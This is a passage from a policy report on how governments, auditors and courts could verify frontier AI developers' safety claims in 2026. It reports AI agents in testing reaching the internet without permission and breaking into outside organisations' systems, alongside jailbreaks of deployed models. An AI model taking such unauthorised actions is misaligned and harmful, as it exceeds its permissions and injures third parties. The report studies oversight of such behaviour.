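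The public may never see a reported incident, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). Beginning in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly totals with the names removed. Those totals should help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers won't be able to use them to compare companies.

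### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older descriptions of the act may therefore list duties that the amendments removed, and the current duties are not yet in force.

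The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. A company could probably write one framework for both.

New York, however, will have a permanent supervisor. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, and lets that office write rules. The rules could settle matters that California leaves to each company, such as how much detail a report needs. Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general will also enforce some of the act's obligations. It is too early to judge how much the office can verify, because that will depend on its rules and staff.

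Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, postpones both the framework and the audit requirements to 1 January 2028, so Illinois can't report before then whether a company has passed.

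Once the audits begin, the company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies. It may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company still chooses the auditor, one of the arrangements the Gujarat experiment replaced.

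The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. This would help verify a claim such as "no model left our research network without approval", because the auditor could compare approvals with records of where the models went. But as with other compliance audits, a pass wouldn't show that the framework itself was good.

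The state may learn less than the auditor. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can request access, but the act again allows redactions. The act exempts from public disclosure any unredacted report that officials hold, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes get one. They could perhaps get it through an investigation, since the company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

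Some less noticed provisions start sooner. From January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly statement that identifies the company, some of its owners and the people who will answer official questions. The penalty is $1,000 a day. Developers also share the cost of running the system, which gives the regulator funding outside the state's general budget. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, a much shorter deadline than California's.

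According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A future federal rule could replace the state's incident reporting only if it also required comparable outside audits. California's SB 53 has no such condition and does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Government testers need an invitation

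The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ specialists who test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Neither is a regulator, and they get access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers, so a company can refuse, offer a limited version or stop cooperating. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor that covered major new models before and after release.

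The two institutes can verify things that a lawyer reading documents cannot. In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. No law required the company to cooperate or to fix the flaws, and the public found out because OpenAI chose to publish an account.

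Officials don't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are freely downloadable. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of attack, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and has a mandate to support American industry, so outsiders have some reason to want another institute to repeat the comparison, which downloadable weights make possible.

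The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which gave readers evidence about the model from a source other than OpenAI. An assessor comparing such results with the company's own should first check that both come from the same version of the model, running with the same classifiers and monitors.

Governments also need to check what the rate measures. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra means that 8.5% of the test requests got through. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can block an account that keeps trying. Still, a government tester could correctly report that a determined attacker usually succeeds, even if the company correctly reports a refusal rate above 90%.

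Neither institute certifies a model as safe. Their tests cover a few dangers over a limited time, and an agreement may keep some findings confidential so that attackers can't use them.

### Lawsuits can compel evidence after the harm

Bonta was able to sue OpenAI without a law specific to AI. His complaint of 16 November relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

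The two claims cover different parts of the public interest. The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told people, while the nuisance claim concerns the danger it allegedly created, including for people who never used its products. The California Attorney General's Office made the economists' argument about externalities when it announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying that the public should not be "forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

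OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The reply has some merit, because disclosing incidents gives prosecutors more evidence, and OpenAI's rivals may conclude that they should publish less. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little. If a court agrees, partial disclosure will look riskier, which could push companies to disclose either fully or not at all.

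The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change its practices could matter much more than the penalty, because OpenAI would have to answer to a judge if it ignored a safeguard.

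Other states have concentrated on harm to users. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful. Florida wants civil penalties and changes that include a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbots, according to Boone.

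Florida combines claims of deceptive trade practices, product liability and negligence. To prove deception, a state has to show that the company misled people. The other two claims depend on whether the product was defective or the company careless, so they can succeed even if the company never promised anything, and they can cover dangers that a safety framework leaves out. But the state has to show that the product or the carelessness caused actual harm, which is difficult when a chatbot was only one of several influences on the user.

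SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general alleges a "web of deceit" in a legal complaint. An assessor should wait for the documents and testimony before treating such an accusation as a verified finding, though settlements may keep some of that evidence private.

A letter has even less force. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Such a letter can start an investigation, but a company can decline to answer it, which it can't do with a subpoena.

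Criminal law also fits poorly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did, people would call it espionage and a likely crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law mainly covers people who intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this attack.

Courts are also slow compared with the technology. California filed its complaint four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind, but in that time OpenAI trained, tested and released Astra.

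### What companies tell investors

Under US securities law, a company that sells shares may not mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can demand records to find out whether it has. If a company told investors that it had never lost control of a model during testing, its incident logs could show that the statement was false, and the company might have to pay penalties to the government and damages to shareholders.

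The US Securities and Exchange Commission has already punished false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the commission accused them of exaggerating their use of the technology. Those cases concerned claims about the firms' abilities, but the same principle applies to claims about safety.

This protection is patchy for the public. Investors care about a danger if it might reduce the value of their shares, and a harm that falls entirely on outsiders may not reduce it. Courts also tend to treat general statements such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to mislead anyone. An assessor may still find it useful to compare the risks a company describes to investors with what it tells customers, since lawyers have usually checked the statements to investors much more carefully.

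### Who can safely speak up

These powers work better if officials know where to look, and employees are often the first to learn of a problem. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it.

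These protections have some force in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and that relief remains in effect during any appeal.

But the act covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Among those who saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack, a security engineer who responded to the June alert would have a good claim to be covered. A researcher who only noticed the agents' message board might not, and the new protections would not cover a contractor at all. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility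 in this way.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" seems too strong. The harder case is a danger that breaks no law. An engineer in June would have seen agents getting onto the internet without permission, with no injuries and no obvious catastrophe, and would have had to decide whether that was a specific and substantial danger before knowing the outcome. Going to a journalist wouldn't have counted as a protected report under the act.

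Illinois has adopted similar protections and also lets employees report to its own supervising agency. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year. If the first publication shows few reports, that could mean that little is going wrong or that few employees believe the law protects them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 on national security grounds. Most of the powers described so far are for checking whether a claim is true, but this order responded to a perceived danger. It showed that a government could intervene against a frontier model without first proving that its developer had lied or broken its own framework.

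That can be a strength. If a model might help an attacker next week, the public can't wait for a yearly audit or a trial. A government may also have intelligence about who wants to misuse a model, which neither the company nor an outside evaluator could obtain.

However, the order verifies very little. A decision that a model endangers national security does not establish whether Anthropic's published test results were accurate, whether its staff followed the Responsible Scaling Policy, or whether its safeguards worked as described. Officials could be right to suspend a model even if its developer had kept every promise. If they were wrong and their evidence was secret, outsiders would have no good way to find out.

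The suspension is therefore evidence that the government was willing to act, but assessing Anthropic's conduct requires other evidence. Likewise, officials who let a suspended model return may have concluded only that the particular danger has passed, not that the company's safety protocol protects the public.

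## Choosing who should do the verifying

In June 2026, no American agency was responsible for examining frontier models and deciding whether people could use them. The government therefore stopped Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, with export controls, which were designed for weapons and other sensitive goods. Mike Masnick of Techdirt writes that the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, and that the tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Officials improvised again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

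Four arrangements could replace this improvisation. Companies could keep vouching for themselves, hire private auditors, answer to an industry body supervised by a public authority, or submit their models to a government agency with the power to block them. Most proposals circulating in December 2026 combine elements of more than one of these.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What would happen before release |
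|---|---|---|
| Meta's position | The company, though the government would see partly trained models | No formal review |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI backs | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Evaluation during development |
| Demis Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary review at first, later a compulsory pass |
| Google's Federal AI Regulation Organization | The company, which would certify itself to an industry-funded body | Certification of any much more capable model |
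| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A compulsory evaluation, but no power to block |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill, blocked in September 2026 | The government | Access 45 days in advance |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Independent evaluators and a new agency | The agency could block the model |
| Dario Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Embedded evaluators, outside testers and the government | Risk assessment, testing and limits on speed |

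### Leaving it to the companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI czar, holds that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline them, rather than a requirement that models be approved in advance. A company that sold a harmful product would pay for the damage, and the developers, who know a model best, would decide how much testing it needs.

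Supporters of this approach also worry about delay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release is held back "even by a month" (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, 2026). He proposes that companies lend the government technical staff and show it partly trained models, with no review at the end. In June, Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for staying ahead of China (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

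Companies sometimes slow down without being ordered to. Anthropic delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that such examples spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. It is plausible that practices that help with hiring spread this way, but harder to believe that a six-week delay would, since Amodei calls a delay of that length very substantial when American companies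 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Liability works badly for the largest harms because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $5 billion on removing the danger, although spending up to $50 billion would be worthwhile for the public. A payment afterwards would not undo a catastrophe, and the injured would first need to find out what had gone wrong, largely from the company's own records. In September, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

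Sacks replies that the fears are overblown and becoming "a panic". If he is right, companies will be able to pay for almost all the harm that occurs, so liability will cover it. Europe's strict product liability rules, which begin on 9 December 2026, will provide some evidence on ordinary harms. The main disagreement is about how likely extraordinary harms are, which a court can't settle in advance.

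### Hiring private auditors

According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to include outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI's federal blueprint also calls for a yearly audit by an independent third party. The main attraction of using outside evaluators is that suitable people already exist and some already work inside the companies, so they could start long before a new agency had hired anyone. OpenAI adds that several evaluators are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper", because each can catch what another misses. Many people outside the industry also want more independent evaluation. An October letter by researchers at two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, calls for shared standards so that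 results are comparable across countries. Pielemeier counts 141 signatories to the letter.

Private auditors cannot make anyone act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix deficiencies. Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. The comparison does overstate METR's position, since Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its monitor to leave.

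In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) questions whether AI needs private auditors at all. The US government uses accredited private firms to assess cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than they could build and certify a private profession. This would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor.

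Anthropic responds by proposing to change how companies get their auditors. Its framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to use external evaluators and account to the government. The Decoder reports that evaluators would be barred from having financial ties to the company, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Pielemeier and colleagues mention random assignment, which was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. But somebody has to run the assignments and punish false statements, so the best version of private auditing depends on a public authority. Google asks for less. It wants established audit firms to check each year, at least at first, whether a company followed its own stated process.

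### An industry body with a regulator above it

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes rules for them, examines them and fines them. In July 2026, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

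The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that met certain scores would count as frontier. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security issues. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

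The companies would help write the first tests. Later, the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so developers couldn't train models to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need very good engineers and a lot of computing power. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), he also argues that companies need predictable procedures in place of emergency restrictions like those on Fable and Mythos. The plan has attracted unusually wide support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Even Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.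 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar proposal that would put the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge, because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body.

Small differences in wording could matter a lot. Kahn describes the review as starting at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum and no minimum. Google's policy paper proposes a weaker body than Hassabis, its AI chief, does. Developers would certify themselves to that body before releasing a significantly more capable model, and it would have no discretionary power to block them. A legislator offered "a FINRA for AI" should therefore ask whether it would test models or only collect developers' certifications.

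Many critics doubt that such a body would be strict with the companies that pay for it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who runs the safety research organisation LawZero, accepts the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but insists on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, with independent audits. Hassabis's essay has no such roadmap. It doesn't give a date for the change or name anyone who would decide that the tests were ready. A review before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

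Hassabis does build in some protection. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the rules could tighten as the danger grew. Kahn defends the plan less enthusiastically, arguing that it may be the closest thing to a regulator that the Trump administration will accept.

### A government agency that can block a model

Anthropic proposed the strongest version of public control in June. Amodei wanted compulsory tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A new agency could test models itself and block any that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. His November outline would also let the government block risky training, and it suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger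 model helps to build the next one. Microsoft had proposed comparable controls in 2023, with licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them.

OpenAI provides much of the argument for a government examiner, even though it doesn't want one with a veto. Its blueprint points out that no private company has the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, or its secure computing facilities. It also says that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Unlike an auditor or an industry board, a government agency answers, at least indirectly, to voters who would bear the risk.

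Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan writes that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest", since a busy summer with several releases would be the easiest time to get a model through unexamined. She proposes a limited extension when the agency is late, instead of automatic permission. She also considers OpenAI's concern legitimate that no single official should be able to censor a company's product.

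Warner's bill would have given the government access 45 days before a release, at least 15 days earlier than under Hassabis's plan. Opponents blocked the bill in September. Early access would have helped officials find problems, but they would also have needed the power to act on them.

The agency might not be capable enough to use that power well. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, implies a budget for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. Khan thinks that would be enough for computing, but that hiring experts would be harder because companies can pay them far more. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI will struggle to find staff if it rejects everyone who has worked for an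 AI company, and if it hires them, it will need rules to keep them away from their former employers' models.

Politicians could also use a blocking power against a company they dislike. Anthropic's proposal limits the power to catastrophic risks and has independent evaluators produce much of the evidence, which would make an arbitrary decision easier to spot. Administrative law would also help, because an agency that makes binding rules has to consult the public and give reasons, and companies can challenge it in court. These safeguards would not have protected Anthropic from the export controls in June, because officials used a power that already existed.

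### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the accusation (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), but Sacks was still repeating it in August 2026.

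Some smaller developers have objected too. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, among the competitors that have pushed back against the leading developers' calls for regulation.

The leaders reply that their proposals leave small companies alone. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. But that protects a company only while its models stay below the frontier. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and OpenAI's blueprint doesn't settle either question.

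The leaders could also gain influence by shaping the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with frontier developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. A company could benefit just by suggesting tests that suit its own models or that cover dangers it has already learned to control. In Khan's words, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." She accepts that the government needs the companies' technical advice, but wants it to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision.

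Sacks's position is hard to make consistent. He fears capture by the leading companies, yet he prefers a body funded by those companies to an agency with its own budget. The companies would also help write the body's first tests. Venture capitalists also have an interest in light regulation, just as Anthropic may have one in heavier regulation. Neither interest shows whether a proposal is good or bad, so it is more useful to ask how the proposal would affect a competent newcomer.

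People who want stricter rules also object to the industry regulating itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) argues for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself warned in November against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

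Fortune (2026) answered Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. But this is weak evidence that newcomers can enter those industries, since an industry can thrive for decades with the same few companies in it.

### What happened in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

Three older industries have tried arrangements like these for long enough to leave a record.

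Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme largely vouched for themselves, and they improved no faster than non-members. King and Lenox showed this in 2000 using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. They measured routine pollution, so they can't rule out that the programme prevented accidents, which are more like the disasters people fear from AI. Still, if members neglected emissions that the government was already measuring, it would be optimistic to assume they took more care over what nobody could see.

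Nuclear power has the most encouraging record. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant and grade it. In Joseph Rees's account, chief executives learn one another's grades at private meetings, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade. Insurers also consider the grades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

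The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't publish the grades it gives nuclear plants, which counts against it if safety schemes are judged by their openness. But operators may speak more freely because their mistakes won't be made public. The public can tolerate this secrecy more easily because a government regulator checks the same plants. If an AI body copied INPO's confidentiality without such a regulator, the public would have to trust it a great deal.

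FINRA's record is much weaker, even though it can fine brokers and has a federal regulator above it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public records of complaints and violations and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, including lawyers who sue brokers, so its count may be too high, but FINRA's count of zero is right only if SLCG was wrong about all 13.

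Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one from time to time than to comply. For example, if compliance costs $20 million a year and a firm expects a $10 million fine every second year, breaking the rules saves it $15 million a year. An AI company that could gain a month on its rivals by skipping a safeguard might save far more, so a fine would have to be very large to deter it. Delaying the company's release would probably work better, since it would lose the time it had hoped to gain.

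### Which conditions hold for AI

A regulator in the background is evidently not enough, because FINRA has one. INPO had several other advantages, only some of which frontier AI shares.

- **Firms suffer for one another's failures.** After Three Mile Island, every operator knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other*. Brokers are in a different position, since a rival's scandal may send them new clients. AI is somewhere in between. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic went back over more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. One company's accident had made another look for its own. But California then sued OpenAI alone, and a customer who lost faith in OpenAI could move to Anthropic the same day.
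- **Competition is weak.** Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in their own regions, so they lost little by helping one another. AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers, and lose money by waiting. This is the biggest difference, and it gives them a reason to keep useful safety lessons to themselves when those lessons also reveal how a model works.
- **There are few firms, and they all belong.** Every American nuclear operator joined INPO. Frontier AI has few developers too, but some of them are in China, and anyone can download certain models. Hassabis would apply his tests to foreign models deployed in the United States. Kahn points out that this would not stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own military.
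- **Inspectors know what good practice looks like.** INPO could compare plants of similar design that had run for years and had plenty of minor faults to learn from. Khan notes that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development.
- **Someone can shut the firm down.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could. No US agency has a standing power of that kind over frontier models, although export controls served the purpose once. The European Commission can order a model off the European market.

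Frontier AI has few developers, so it meets one of these conditions fairly well, and it partly meets two others. An industry body could still be useful, but there is reason to doubt that it would do as well in AI as INPO did. This suggests that a public authority would have to supply what the industry lacks, above all a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from moving first.

### The four arrangements side by side

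The ratings below describe the United States at the end of 2026. Several of them would change with money or a new law.

| | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Power to compel | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies vouch for themselves | Highest | Immediate | None | None, unless a court steps in later | Total, since the company judges itself |
| Private auditors | High, but few people have it | Quick to start, with months for a thorough audit | Low if the company chooses and pays, higher if someone else does | None of their own | High if they depend on repeat business |
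| Industry body under public supervision | Potentially high, with industry money | Up to 30 days a model in Hassabis's plan, after some time to set up | Depends on the board and the funding | Strong if the law makes a pass compulsory, weak until then | High, as with FINRA |
| Government agency | Thin at present, but with unique access to secrets | Slow to build, and likely to fall behind when several models arrive at once | High from companies, lower from politicians | Strongest | Moderate, mainly through shared tests and staff who move between the two |

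The choice can vary with the danger. For a privacy failure or a faulty product, a company's own checks backed by liability may be enough, because the victims can sue and the company can pay. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, somebody who doesn't profit from releasing the model has to have the power to stop it. The industry evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports any one design for the testing.

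The testing itself could reasonably go to whoever can do it soonest, which in 2026 means private evaluators, preferably ones a public authority has assigned. An industry body could take over the routine work if it had to send its findings to an agency, as INPO sometimes did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But with only about five developers to cover, a well-funded agency might soon need neither private evaluators nor an industry body.

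The order in which Congress acts may matter as much as the design. OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same dangers. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, it would remove the state laws before anything could replace them. Anthropic opposes overriding the states unless the federal rules are at least as strict, and Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Congress may now act on these proposals. A bill could keep the state laws in force until the federal examiner had evaluated, say, one model from each leading company. This would also give the companies a reason to help the examiner succeed.

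## A worked assessment of the White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI, since Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures. The accord is short enough to check line by line against the seven questions for judging whether a protocol serves the public interest.

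Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not this accord.

### What the companies signed

The commitments are titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under the commitments, each company should set up four layers of controls and audits.

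The accord gave no dates for any of this. On 3 December, the companies agreed the first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening, Stan reports.

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027. |
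| Internal review | "Empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems. | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. |
| External audit | "Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls operate as intended. | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. No date for finishing an audit. |
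| Board oversight | Give an independent committee of directors reports from the other three layers, and have it ensure that the company fixes any problems. | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027. |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The design resembles how listed companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both. Financial auditors also work to published standards, publish their opinions and answer to a public oversight board, but the four layers reproduce only what happens inside the company.

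### How much "should" commits them to

Reporters have described the force of the promises in three ways. Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish the four layers. Free Press Journal writes that they "must", which sounds like a legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) write in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that they "would".

"Should" is the weakest of these words, because saying that something should be done does not commit the speaker to doing it. But Mascellino also reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law, so it seems fair to hold the companies to them.

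Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding". The two descriptions are compatible because the signatories have given their word, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

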